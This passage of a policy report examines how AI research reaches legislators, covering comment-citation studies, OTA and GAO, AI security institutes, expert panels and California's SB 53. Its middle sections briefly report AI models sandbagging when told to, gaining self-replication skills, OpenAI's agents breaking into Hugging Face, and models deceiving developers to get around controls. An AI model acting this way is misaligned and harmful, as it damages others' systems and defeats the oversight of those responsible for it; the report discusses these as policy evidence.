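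An institute that tests models by agreement with their developers also risks losing a developer's future cooperation if it publishes a damaging result. Compulsory access would make it easier for the institute to publish its findings, though ministers could still decide what it investigates.

### What different groups cite to US agencies

Interests may also affect which evidence people present. Sarah Tran and three colleagues at the University of Washington studied this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using comments that organisations and individuals sent to US federal agencies. When an agency proposes a rule, it must invite comments and consider them. Tran and colleagues looked at 40 dockets (the public files for proposed rules and requests for information) that concerned AI and led to a government response. They began with 13,698 comments and removed duplicates, attachments such as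 reports, and anything shorter than two pages. Most of the short comments came from individuals.

This left 2,664 comments. Tran and colleagues used language models to extract the sources and checked samples by hand. Of the 26,540 citations they classified, 54% were to websites, 20% to research articles, 19% to government sources and 6% to laws or court cases.

Long comments contain more citations, so the researchers compared groups at equal length. For a comment of typical length, their model predicts about four citations from a business and nearly ten from a university. The first three columns of figures below give each group's rate as a multiple of the business rate. An asterisk means the difference from businesses could easily be due to chance. The last column shows how much of the research each group cited came from the commenter's own organisation.

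| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Legal sources | Own research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 15.6% |
| University | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2* | 40.3% |
| Civil society | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 13.7% |
| Government | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* | 15.6% |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 | 1.6% |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Not given |

Tran and colleagues conclude that the comments give little support to the idea that businesses use them for information capture. Businesses did not overwhelm agencies with references, but Wagner's theory is about the volume and complexity of information, and comparing comments at equal length removes differences in volume. The researchers also excluded attached reports, where a company might put its most technical material, and did not measure how hard the comments were to understand. Information capture can also consist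 of withholding evidence, which would lead to fewer citations. The results could therefore have arisen with or without information capture.

The business category is also very broad, covering companies from every industry, so its average is weak evidence about the few that develop frontier models. Tran and colleagues write that the low number of citations conflicts with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy. That criticism would be fair to make of a company that called for such policy and then sent an agency a comment with no evidence, but they do not identify one.

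Some of the websites may contain research. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that this category can include technical reports and company blog posts, and a system card on a developer's site would probably count too. Strauss and colleagues found no papers by Anthropic in OpenAlex, one of the databases that Tran and colleagues used to identify research, and had to collect them from the company's own site. The gap between universities and businesses is too large for this to explain fully, but businesses may cite somewhat more research than the table shows.

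### Who cites their own work

In Tran and colleagues' data, 15.6% of the research articles that businesses cited were their own, compared with 40.3% for universities. These figures do not support the paper's statement that business commenters "most often refer to their own research". When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of it consisted of preprints, compared with 39% for universities. But because universities cited so much more of their own work, their own preprints still made up a larger share of all the research they cited, about 16% compared with 10% for businesses.

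The university figure also overstates the bias. A citation counts as a self-citation if any author of the cited paper works for the organisation that sent the comment, even if a Stanford law professor is citing a Stanford computer scientist she has never met. This definition excludes a trade association citing a paper by one of its member companies, or a company citing a university study it funded. Someone studying bias would need to record who paid for a paper as well as where its authors worked.

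The table covers only research, which accounts for 792 of the 3,817 self-citations in the study. Most of the others were presumably links to organisations' own websites. When Tran and colleagues counted all self-citations, they found no reliable difference between the types of commenter. Just over half of the 779 organisations they examined cited themselves at least once.

However, the top 38 commenters made 54.8% of all self-citations, an average of about 55 each. They were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. An organisation that sends many long comments will cite itself more often, but even after allowing for the length of comments and the number of citations, some organisations cited themselves several times as often as others of the same type. An official who wants to know whether a comment relies on its author's own work should therefore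 check its references rather than guess from the type of organisation.

Self-citation is misleading when a comment leaves out other people's research on the same question. But if only one group has tested a model, that group has to cite itself.

### Preprints in the comments

Among citations to research articles, 41.9% were to preprints. The raw share ranged from 26% for trade associations to 51% for civil society groups. The differences between commenter types were no longer statistically significant after Tran and colleagues adjusted for comment length and variation between organisations. By the time of the study, 43.5% of the 921 distinct preprints had appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. Some of the rest may have failed peer review, but many were recent and could still be going through it.

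Tran and colleagues say that their result nearly matches Suh and colleagues' figure of 40% for AI policy documents. The similarity is a coincidence, because the 40% is the share of academic papers that cited at least one preprint, not the share of citations that went to preprints.

### What the comments can show about legislators

Tran and colleagues studied the comments agencies received but not how agencies used them. They cite Alexander Love's research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the times an agency cited a comment, it had not changed the binding text in response. Agencies often cite comments they reject because they may have to defend the rule in court. Other research suggests that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have more influence than others on final rules. If so, a business may have more influence than a university despite citing fewer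 sources.

The results are even less certain to hold for legislatures. Many of the same organisations send evidence to committees, so their habits may be similar. But Congress does not have to consider every submission or explain why it rejected one, and members may never see the references. The results for agencies are also somewhat uncertain, because the study describes 40 dockets but its main statistical results list only 26 for the same 2,664 comments. The other 14 may have had no comments left after filtering, in which case the evidence comes from fewer decisions than the headline figure suggests.

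### Issue advocates and honest brokers

Tran and colleagues interpret their results using a distinction from *The Honest Broker*, a 2007 book by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. An issue advocate argues for a particular policy and tries to narrow the choice, while an honest broker sets out a range of policies so that others can choose. Pielke also describes a science arbiter, who answers factual questions without recommending anything, and a pure scientist, who does research without considering how policymakers might use it.

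Suppose a committee is considering whether to license frontier developers. A science arbiter could tell it how often AI agents exceeded their instructions in tests. An issue advocate would argue for or against licences. An honest broker would compare licences with audits, stricter liability and leaving the law unchanged, and explain the evidence on each. The name "honest broker" is slightly unfair to advocates, who can also be honest about the evidence and their aims. A legislature needs advocates to explain why a policy is worth adopting, but it also needs to know what they left out.

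Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as honest brokers because they cited more of every kind of source than businesses did. They compare universities and government bodies to science arbiters and call businesses issue advocates. But the number and variety of citations cannot show which role someone is playing. A campaign group could cite 50 papers, laws and government reports, all in support of a ban, while a company could fairly compare four policies in a short comment with two references. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record which policies the comments supported. Elsewhere they suggest that civil society groups were "drawing on whatever sources support their position", which is much closer to issue advocacy.

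Other research confirms that people can cite a lot of evidence and still be selective, like the two institutes that Furnas and colleagues compared on the minimum wage.

Researchers would have to read the comments to apply Pielke's distinction properly. They could record how many policies each comment describes, whether it gives evidence for more than one of them, and whether it mentions findings that weaken its case. They could then check whether comments with more citations do better on these measures. Committee members can apply a simpler version of this test by asking any witness for the best alternative to their proposal and the evidence for that alternative.

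## Government institutes, expert panels and advisers that bring research to legislators

Witnesses rarely volunteer the best alternative to their own proposal. Legislators who want several options, with the evidence for each, can turn to intermediary bodies, which select, check and summarise research for policymakers. Some work for a legislature, others for one government or many.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

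In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that congressional committees too often took advice from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. Unlike the President, Congress had no experts of its own. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give members early notice of the good and bad effects of new technologies.

According to the Congressional Research Service's history of the agency, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, committee chairs could request a study for themselves, the senior minority member or a majority of the committee, but other members could not. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, set OTA's policies and approved the studies. A staff of about 140 did the work with many contractors and outside experts. The reports set out policy options without recommending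 any. OTA produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings.

The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, an opinion piece in favour of reviving OTA, describes one of its studies. In 1980 Congress was considering a bill to make manufacturers add chemical markers to explosives so that investigators could trace them after a bombing. Manufacturers said the markers would be costly and ineffective. Police, airport-safety officials and weapons engineers each knew part of the answer and had their own preferences. OTA found that the markers could help investigators but had real problems of safety and cost, and it explained the trade-offs of each option. Congress rejected the requirement, as the manufacturers wanted, so the study may not have changed the result, but members no longer had to rely on the manufacturers'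 claims. A similar study of the AI Kill Switch Act could examine whether a developer can shut down copies of a model that run on other people's computers, and what the necessary equipment would cost.

Both supporters and critics said OTA's most common fault was slowness. Its thorough research and review could take 18 months or more, and some reports came out after Congress had made its decision.

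Critics also accused OTA of bias. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised its independence and quality control but claimed that one of its divisions had set out to discredit President Reagan's planned missile shield. Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, later replied that the technology clearly would not work as claimed, "so they said so". A complaint from one party is weak evidence of bias, since an honest assessment of a President's favourite project will sometimes disappoint his supporters. But Democrats controlled the House, and so chaired its committees, from OTA's founding until 1995, which gave Republicans there reason to see OTA as an office that mainly answered the other side's questions.

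In a 1990 survey of congressional staff, half the respondents called the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) very useful and none called it "not useful". When Republicans won both chambers and set out to shrink the government, Ron Packard, who managed the relevant spending bill in the House, acknowledged that OTA had done a good job but argued that other agencies could do the same work. OTA disagreed, describing its analysis in *The OTA Legacy* as deeper and more technical than the quick information that the Congressional Research Service supplied. OTA closed on 29 September 1995 after Congress stopped its funding. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office just by funding it again.

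Germany kept its equivalent of OTA, and that office published a study of generative AI for parliament six months after ChatGPT launched, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. A technology assessment office can therefore work faster than OTA often did.

### The Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has taken over some of OTA's work. It began publishing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a specialist science team in 2019. According to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), the team started with 49 staff and expected to have 175 in 2025. By early 2025 it had published 32 assessments, including two on generative AI. GAO often chooses the subjects itself, to serve several committees at once.

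GAO also offers quicker help. It produces two-page briefings in three months, and its specialists can advise a member on a draft bill in as little as 24 hours. It reported in 2025 that it had responded to every request from Congress on science and technology.

Full reports take much longer. GAO has aimed to issue technology assessments within 12 months, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, an undated overview from a network of European parliamentary technology offices. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) took 23 months. The four senators who hosted the private AI forums of 2023 had asked GAO for a way to compare the United States with other countries in AI. GAO's staff searched the literature, interviewed and surveyed experts, met with 24 of them, and had GAO's own specialists review the draft. In May 2026 the senators received a four-step method,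 which someone still has to apply to find out whether the United States is ahead.

If the lead changed every seven weeks, the best AI model would have changed about 14 times while GAO worked on its report. This matters more for a ranking of countries, which might have been out of date on publication, than for a method. The report is also about competition between countries, so it would be of little use to a committee worried about loss of control.

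Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that GAO's science team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA.

### Proposals to rebuild expertise in Congress

Five House members, one of them a Republican, introduced a bill on 29 October 2026 to revive OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up, had drafted two other bills in July. Its *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would give GAO's science team a basis in law, and its *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would give Congress a chief science adviser.

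| Proposal | What it would create | Who could ask for help | Funding in the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Office of Technology | A revived OTA | Any member or committee, but the board would approve major assessments | None |
| Tech FUTURES Act | A ten-year legal basis for GAO's science team | Any member or committee | $13.4 million a year |
| Tech CONNECT Act | A science and technology adviser with a staff | Any member or committee | None |

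The bill to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) responds to most of the old complaints about the office. OTA would have to answer requests for technical help within 14 days, and would coordinate with the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplicating work. Its board would try to balance the number of major assessments that each party requested, and would publish the director's annual report on the figures. These figures would show whether both parties could get studies, but they wouldn't measure the fairness of the studies.

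The bill's prospects depend on time and money. Congress had about two months left to pass it when its sponsors introduced it, and similar bills had already failed, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, they will have to reintroduce it. CSRL's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* reports that 34 representatives asked for $6 million in May 2025 to restore OTA. That would be enough to start an office but not to replace the old one, whose last full budget was about $22 million, or $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million.

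The Tech FUTURES Act would improve something that already exists, so it could help members sooner. But $13.4 million is only about $77,000 for each of the 175 staff GAO expected to have, so GAO would probably need to pay much of the cost from its general budget. Being established in law also gives limited protection, since OTA was established in law and still closed.

Under the Tech CONNECT Act, either chamber could dismiss the adviser by passing a resolution, so an adviser could lose the job for findings that angered the majority in just one chamber. The bill also requires monthly briefings for members and staff with contributions from "leaders in technology industries", but does not require any from academics or critics. Congress already hears a good deal from industry, so it would gain more from briefings that included people who could question the companies' claims.

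### AI security institutes

None of these proposals would give Congress a laboratory for testing frontier models. Governments have set up separate institutes for that. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, examined the original British, American and Japanese institutes. All three were technical government bodies that did research, helped to develop standards and worked with other countries, but had no power to regulate. The European Union's AI Office also tests models, but it can enforce the AI Act.

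An institute without these powers, like the UK AI Security Institute, needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. Araujo and colleagues describe the institutes' relationship with industry as close and productive, but report the criticism that it might affect the institutes' impartiality.

Since the UK institute belongs to the government, MPs can question its staff but cannot order a test. They can, however, read what it publishes. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 draws on tests of more than 30 models since November 2023. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), a summary by a technology trade association, lists these findings among others:

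- The institute found universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of harmful request, for every system it tested.
- Models increasingly had some of the skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet, but were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.
- Models could deliberately do badly on a test when told to, but the institute had not caught any doing so on their own initiative.
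- Models that anyone can download and modify were about four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

The last finding matters for laws that would require developers to put strong safeguards on closed models with dangerous abilities. If the gap stays the same, people could download a model with similar abilities within about eight months and remove its safeguards. Such a law might still be worthwhile, but legislators would need to use those months to prepare other defences.

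Another finding was out of date within seven months. In December 2025 frontier models still struggled with realistic multi-stage cyberattacks, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The institute presented combined results to show general trends. A committee can learn from them that some developers protect their models much better than others, but it has to ask the institute which developers have weaker protections.

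The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation that named the Chinese company DeepSeek and criticised its models. It did not need DeepSeek's cooperation, because anyone could download the models. That may have made it easier to publish bad results, though the US government's rivalry with China is also a likely reason it did so.

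In June 2026 President Trump asked developers to submit advanced models to the government voluntarily, up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, his order told the Treasury and the security agencies to develop a classified process for testing the models. The agencies can use secret intelligence in such tests, but most legislators will not see the results unless someone briefs them. In September, Schumer tried to get this kind of information by demanding a classified briefing for all senators.

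### The International AI Safety Report

Government leaders asked for the International AI Safety Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. No legislature commissioned it, but legislators rely on it in their documents. Yoshua Bengio led the team of more than 30 people who wrote the 2026 edition. Staff from the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, the Canadian research institute that Bengio founded, ran its secretariat.

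Bengio and colleagues describe two rounds of review. Outside specialists first read early drafts of the sections in their fields. A complete draft then went to senior researchers, to companies and civil society organisations, and to a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are headquartered. The writers decided which comments to accept. Governments have less control over this report than over those of the UN's climate panel, whose summaries they approve line by line.

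The 18 companies that reviewed the draft include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. They could correct mistakes about their own models, and perhaps press for gentler wording. Thirty organisations appear as civil society reviewers, but one, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's technology industry. Some reviewers were also close to the writers. For example, a member of SaferAI, a non-profit that reviewed the draft, led a chapter. In a field this small, it would be hard to find many qualified reviewers with no connection to the writers.

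The contributors did not all agree. The writing group included Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, who had publicly disagreed about how much evidence AI policy needs. Sayash Kapoor, another of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, both doubt that anyone can give a meaningful probability of catastrophe. Bengio, who had ultimate responsibility for the text, is much more worried. The writers dealt with some disagreements by describing a range of outcomes, as in their scenarios for progress up to 2030. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any other contributor or any government, so legislators can't assume that all of the more than 100 experts endorse every sentence.

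The report makes no specific policy recommendations, which probably helps people with such different views work on it together. A legislator can use it to learn what researchers know about a safeguard, but not whether to require it.

Annual publication is too slow for some findings, so Bengio's team issued two shorter updates between the first and second editions, in October and November 2025. The second edition, published in February 2026, still came out too early to cover the attack on Hugging Face.

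### The UN and EU panels

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and it must produce an annual report that is relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. By December 2026 the panel had published its preliminary report and its brief on the Hugging Face attack. The panel covers a wider range of AI's effects than Bengio and colleagues, who narrowed their 2026 edition partly to complement it.

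Bengio leads one of these projects and co-chairs the other, and both draw on much of the same research. If they reach the same conclusion about loss of control, a legislator should not count it as two independent findings.

The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office and national regulators. In June 2025 the European Commission invited applications for 60 places on the panel. Unlike the UN panel, it can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and this can lead the office to investigate the developer. Because the panel reports to regulators, members of the European Parliament may have to ask the Commission what it has found.

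### Technical fellows in legislators' offices

Reports are of little use to legislators' offices if nobody there has time to read them. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that congressional staff come to him with no instructions except that their boss "wants to do something on AI". Some fellowships put someone with technical knowledge in the office. The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress places technologists with members of Congress. Hammond's organisation instead runs a fellowship for conservatives that trains people who already work in government.

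A fellow can read a draft bill before outside witnesses see it and tell a member which claims in a company's briefing to question. Because fellows have this access, people worry about who pays them. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through the organisation that runs the Horizon Fellowship. Critics objected that the foundation had links to leading AI companies and wanted Washington to focus on catastrophic risks.

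As with think tanks, a funder can have influence just by choosing whom to support. If a programme mostly selects people who already worry about catastrophe, members will hear more about it, even if every fellow gives honest advice. Fellows may also avoid offending organisations that could employ them later.

Kosar still thinks privately funded fellowships are broadly good, especially if they persuade people with technical skills to stay in government. Without fellows, an office may have to rely more on company lobbyists. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic $6 million between them. Much of this lobbying was not about AI, but the total of $48.5 million is slightly more than OTA's last budget in today's money. Kosar asks why Congress depends on the private sector for expertise "when the legislative branch can just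 hire it itself". Congress could afford to, since even $100 million is tiny compared with federal spending, but he adds that voters often think it has too many staff already.

Members can reduce the risk by publishing who pays each fellow and keeping fellows away from decisions in which their funders have a direct interest. The Congressional Office of Technology would face a similar problem because it could borrow specialists from companies and universities for up to a year, though the bill to create it requires measures to prevent or limit conflicts of interest. The Tech FUTURES Act would instead set up a fellowship within GAO, so fellows would not depend on a private donor.

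### Evidence Week 2026

Researchers can also explain their work to legislators directly. At Evidence Week in Westminster, which the charity Sense about Science organises, they meet MPs, peers and parliamentary staff in small groups. *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* (Wymes, 2026) describes how a team from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative took part.

The team spent months preparing a talk of under five minutes on how the UK can secure access to frontier AI that does not depend on others. It was one of six groups giving briefings at the same time in a room off Westminster Hall. Few conversations followed the prepared talk. Some visitors knew the subject in detail, while others were new to many of the ideas. They asked about national security, economic growth, infrastructure and skills, and the team brought researchers from several fields to answer their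 questions.

Visitors can quickly find out whether a researcher understands the problem Parliament is facing, which is hard to judge from an abstract. But the Oxford team brought recommendations as well as findings, and visitors heard only one side, as in other private briefings. The format also favours universities that can spare several people for an afternoon and months of preparation. Research England, a public funder of English universities, paid for the Oxford team to take part.

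Wymes thought the relationships that began there were perhaps more valuable than any single briefing. Many conversations ended with people exchanging contact details, so an MP who has to vote on an AI amendment at short notice may know whom to call.

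## Whether research changes what legislators do

An MP who has met a researcher may still vote as before. A legislator may receive research, understand it, change position because of it, or write it into law, and each of these steps can happen without the next. A later step can also happen without an earlier one, as when a legislator copies a proposal into a bill without reading the research behind it.

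A dispute over an AI copyright bill in California shows why the four outcomes need separate measures. Pamela Samuelson, a law professor at Berkeley, told a hearing that federal law limits what states can do about copyright. She and half a dozen colleagues thought the courts would probably strike the bill down. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, told the newsletter Decoded that she disagreed and would press on, but would use what she had learned at the hearing to rework it. She had received the evidence and apparently understood it, and it may change the bill's wording, but it did not change her position.

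### An experiment on emails to state legislators

The best-known experiment on legislators and AI policy measures little beyond the first outcome. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the experiment. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Each legislator received one of six messages, assigned at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI.

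Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition system misidentified him, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others gave neutral expert information with fact sheets. A control group received only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website. Schiff and Schiff also varied the subject, with some messages covering economics and geopolitics and others covering social and ethical effects.

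Legislators counted as engaged if they clicked on the story, the fact sheet or the webinar registration link, or if they attended the webinar. Stories increased engagement by 30% compared with the control message, and expert information did about as well. Economic and ethical messages did equally well, regardless of the legislator's party.

The 30% is a relative increase. If 5% of the control group had engaged, for example, 6.5% of the legislators sent stories would have done so, and more than nine in ten would still have ignored the message. The comparison also favours both kinds of AI message, because a description of an unfamiliar think tank gives a busy legislator little reason to click. The experiment shows that content about AI attracts more interest than an organisation's description of itself, and that stories attract about as much interest as facts.

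Schiff and Schiff call the stories "just as persuasive" as expert information, but they measured email opens and clicks, which don't show whether anyone was persuaded. A legislator may click on a fact sheet and close it, or read it and disagree. An aide may have clicked instead. Some security software also follows links automatically to check that they are safe. Random assignment should spread these false clicks evenly between the groups, but they would still inflate the overall click rate. A recorded open is weaker evidence than a click, because some email programs load images automatically, which marks a message as opened even if nobody has read it.

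In the experiment described in *Which information do politicians pay attention to*, researchers also treated clicks as attention. About four weeks before an election, they emailed party candidates a link to a report on climate change or schools. Party may matter more on some subjects than on others. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) found that Democratic and Republican state legislators responded differently to material about behavioural health.

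Schiff and Schiff found that legislators were more likely to engage if their state had not yet passed a law on AI, and also if their legislature had more staff and longer sessions. Legislatures with few resources may therefore use the information least, even though they may need it most. Even in California, which has one of the best-staffed state legislatures, members valued non-partisan research on health but underused it, according to the interviews in *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*. Proposed remedies include limiting how many bills members may introduce and guaranteeing them enough time to read each one.

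### What state legislators thought about AI

In December 2021 the same researchers and a colleague emailed a survey to 7,355 legislators (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, *How New Issues Become Polarized*, 2026). They received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, not including California, a response rate of about 2%. Even if the 129 were a random sample, the overall percentages could easily be wrong by eight or nine points, and those for the roughly 43 Democrats by 15. The sample was probably not random, because legislators who care about AI are more likely to answer a survey about it.

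Among those who answered, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties did not differ significantly on either question, but they differed more over methods. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support more AI expertise within government, which makes it harder to build a public institute that could supply legislators with evidence.

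The survey also covered whom legislators should listen to. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, and academics slightly lower. But on the ethical and social effects of AI, both parties ranked academics and think tanks second of seven groups. Republicans may therefore listen more to an academic who addresses a specific question than to one who advises on AI generally.

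These answers describe positions, but not what caused them or whether research could change them. They also predate ChatGPT. Respondents were thinking about facial recognition, hiring software and self-driving cars, and a legislator who wanted to regulate those in 2021 might view frontier models differently today.

### Experiments that measure changes of position

Legislators who ask for a briefing on a bill may already support it, so a researcher who wants to find out whether information changes their positions has to control who receives it. Zelizer (2018) did this in *Legislating while Learning*, using field experiments in a US state legislature. In the study of staff briefings, he briefed about 75 legislators, each on four bills drawn at random from 16, according to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. He could then check whether legislators were more likely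 to co-sponsor the bills they had been briefed on.

On average, briefings increased legislators' support for bills, which Zelizer attributes to legislators becoming less uncertain about what a bill would do. The effect was largest for bills that legislators were already inclined to support on ideological grounds, so the briefings mostly helped them act on existing views. Legislators also took cues from close colleagues, and a cue combined with a briefing had more effect than the two would have had separately. In another experiment, group discussion appeared to reduce partisan division over bills.

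Co-sponsoring a bill is a public act, so it is much better evidence of a change in position than a click. But many of the bills concerned veterans, who have support in both parties and few organised opponents. A briefing on frontier AI would compete with company lobbyists, campaigners and party leaders. The importance of cues suggests a researcher might do better to brief one well-informed member thoroughly than to send everyone a short summary.

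Experiments with mayors come closer to showing that research can change policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of studies, and changed their beliefs after learning them. They valued studies with larger samples more, which suggests they understood something about research quality. In a second experiment, telling mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters.

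Reminder letters are cheap and simple, researchers had already tested them, and a mayor can introduce them without winning a vote. A law on frontier AI has none of these advantages. A legislator convinced by research still needs a majority, and no one can point to a place where the policy has already worked.

Researchers have also tested the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a model that matches academics with offices in the US Congress. In the pilot, ten offices made 79 requests for evidence on children and young people. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that, in a later randomised trial, the collaboration increased the use of research evidence in legislation. *Proceedings from the 13th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* describes how Long, Green and colleagues measured such use by surveying 80 congressional staff and examining the text of bills.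 Bill text is closer to law than anything else these experiments measure, but most bills in Congress never pass, and a sponsor can add references to research without changing what a bill would do.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

No experiment has tracked research on frontier AI through to a statute, but anyone can follow a case in California through public documents. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He objected that the bill covered models because of their size and cost, without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings. He then commissioned a working group, which published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June.

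The final version sets out eight principles and takes no position on any bill. It combines experiments on AI models with lessons from consumer products, energy and the early internet, and describes its approach as "trust but verify". Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the principles with the act's text.

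| Subject | Working group's principles | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | More public information on data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before release, and later effects | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. They need not disclose their data sources or a model's later effects | Partly adopted |
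| Incident reporting | A system for reporting harm after release | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Adopted, but only for the gravest incidents |
| Whistleblowers | Clear legal protection | Protection for employees whose work involves the risk of critical incidents, and an anonymous reporting channel inside large developers | Adopted for some staff |
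| Third-party assessment | Outside evaluations, and legal safe harbours for those who carry them out | Large developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but need not use any. No safe harbour | Mostly dropped |
| Thresholds | Thresholds that suit the purpose of each rule and can change over time | Covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A state department recommends updates each year | Adopted |

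The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows why these differences matter. Three of the act's four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack caused none of these. It could qualify only under the fourth, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the attack met this definition. The working group had wanted incident reports to help officials discover harms they had not expected, which is difficult if the law lists the harms in advance.

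The weak rule on third-party assessment is the largest departure. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement shortly before the final vote. The act also adds no legal protection for researchers who test models without a developer's permission. Legislators will therefore get more information from companies but few new ways to check it.

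### Other explanations for SB 53

There is good evidence that the working group influenced the act. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, first set out the contents of SB 53 in February 2025. That version protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers. In July, about three weeks after the group's final report, he added the rules on transparency and incident reporting and said they were based on the group's recommendations. The act's opening findings credit the working group with "sound principles" and repeat several of its sentences almost word for word.

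But Wiener already had these ideas before the working group's report. SB 1047 contained whistleblower protections and requirements for developers to publish a safety protocol, report incidents within 72 hours and undergo annual audits. It also used the same computing threshold as SB 53, 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 left out the more demanding parts of SB 1047, including the duty to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and the requirement to be able to shut a model down completely. Someone who compared only the 2025 report with the 2025 act would credit the report with rules that the legislature had passed a year earlier.

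Similar ideas were circulating in other states. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that legislators in New York and Illinois were considering bills that would require safety protocols and annual third-party audits. Legislators also learn from each other. According to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026), Wiener belongs to a group chat of nine Democrats from seven states. Alex Bores of the New York State Assembly founded it in 2025, after members realised that lobbyists were going from state to state and sometimes telling legislators different things. The chat may not have affected SB 53, but provisions can spread through it without anyone consulting the research.

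Lobbying is another possible explanation. Major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so a law requiring them would cost these companies little, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Compulsory audits would have cost more. The same provisions would likely have survived whether companies had successfully resisted the expensive ones or Wiener had dropped those himself to avoid a second veto, so the bill's text cannot show which happened.

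The working group's main contribution may have been political. Wiener needed Newsom's signature, and the report Newsom had commissioned was a good guide to what he might sign. Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's leaders, had publicly criticised SB 1047, so her name on the report also made it harder for opponents to dismiss the new bill as a repeat of it. Wiener would have had reason to follow the report even if he had learned nothing about AI from it. That would be strategic use of research, as Furnas and colleagues describe it, though the report may also have persuaded Newsom that transparency rules were worthwhile.

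Most likely, the report helped determine when California acted and what form the law took, while most of the ideas came from the earlier bill. A researcher could test this by interviewing Wiener's and Newsom's staff and comparing each version of SB 53 with the letters companies and campaigners sent at the time. It would be especially useful to know what Wiener planned to add to the bill before he saw the draft report in March.

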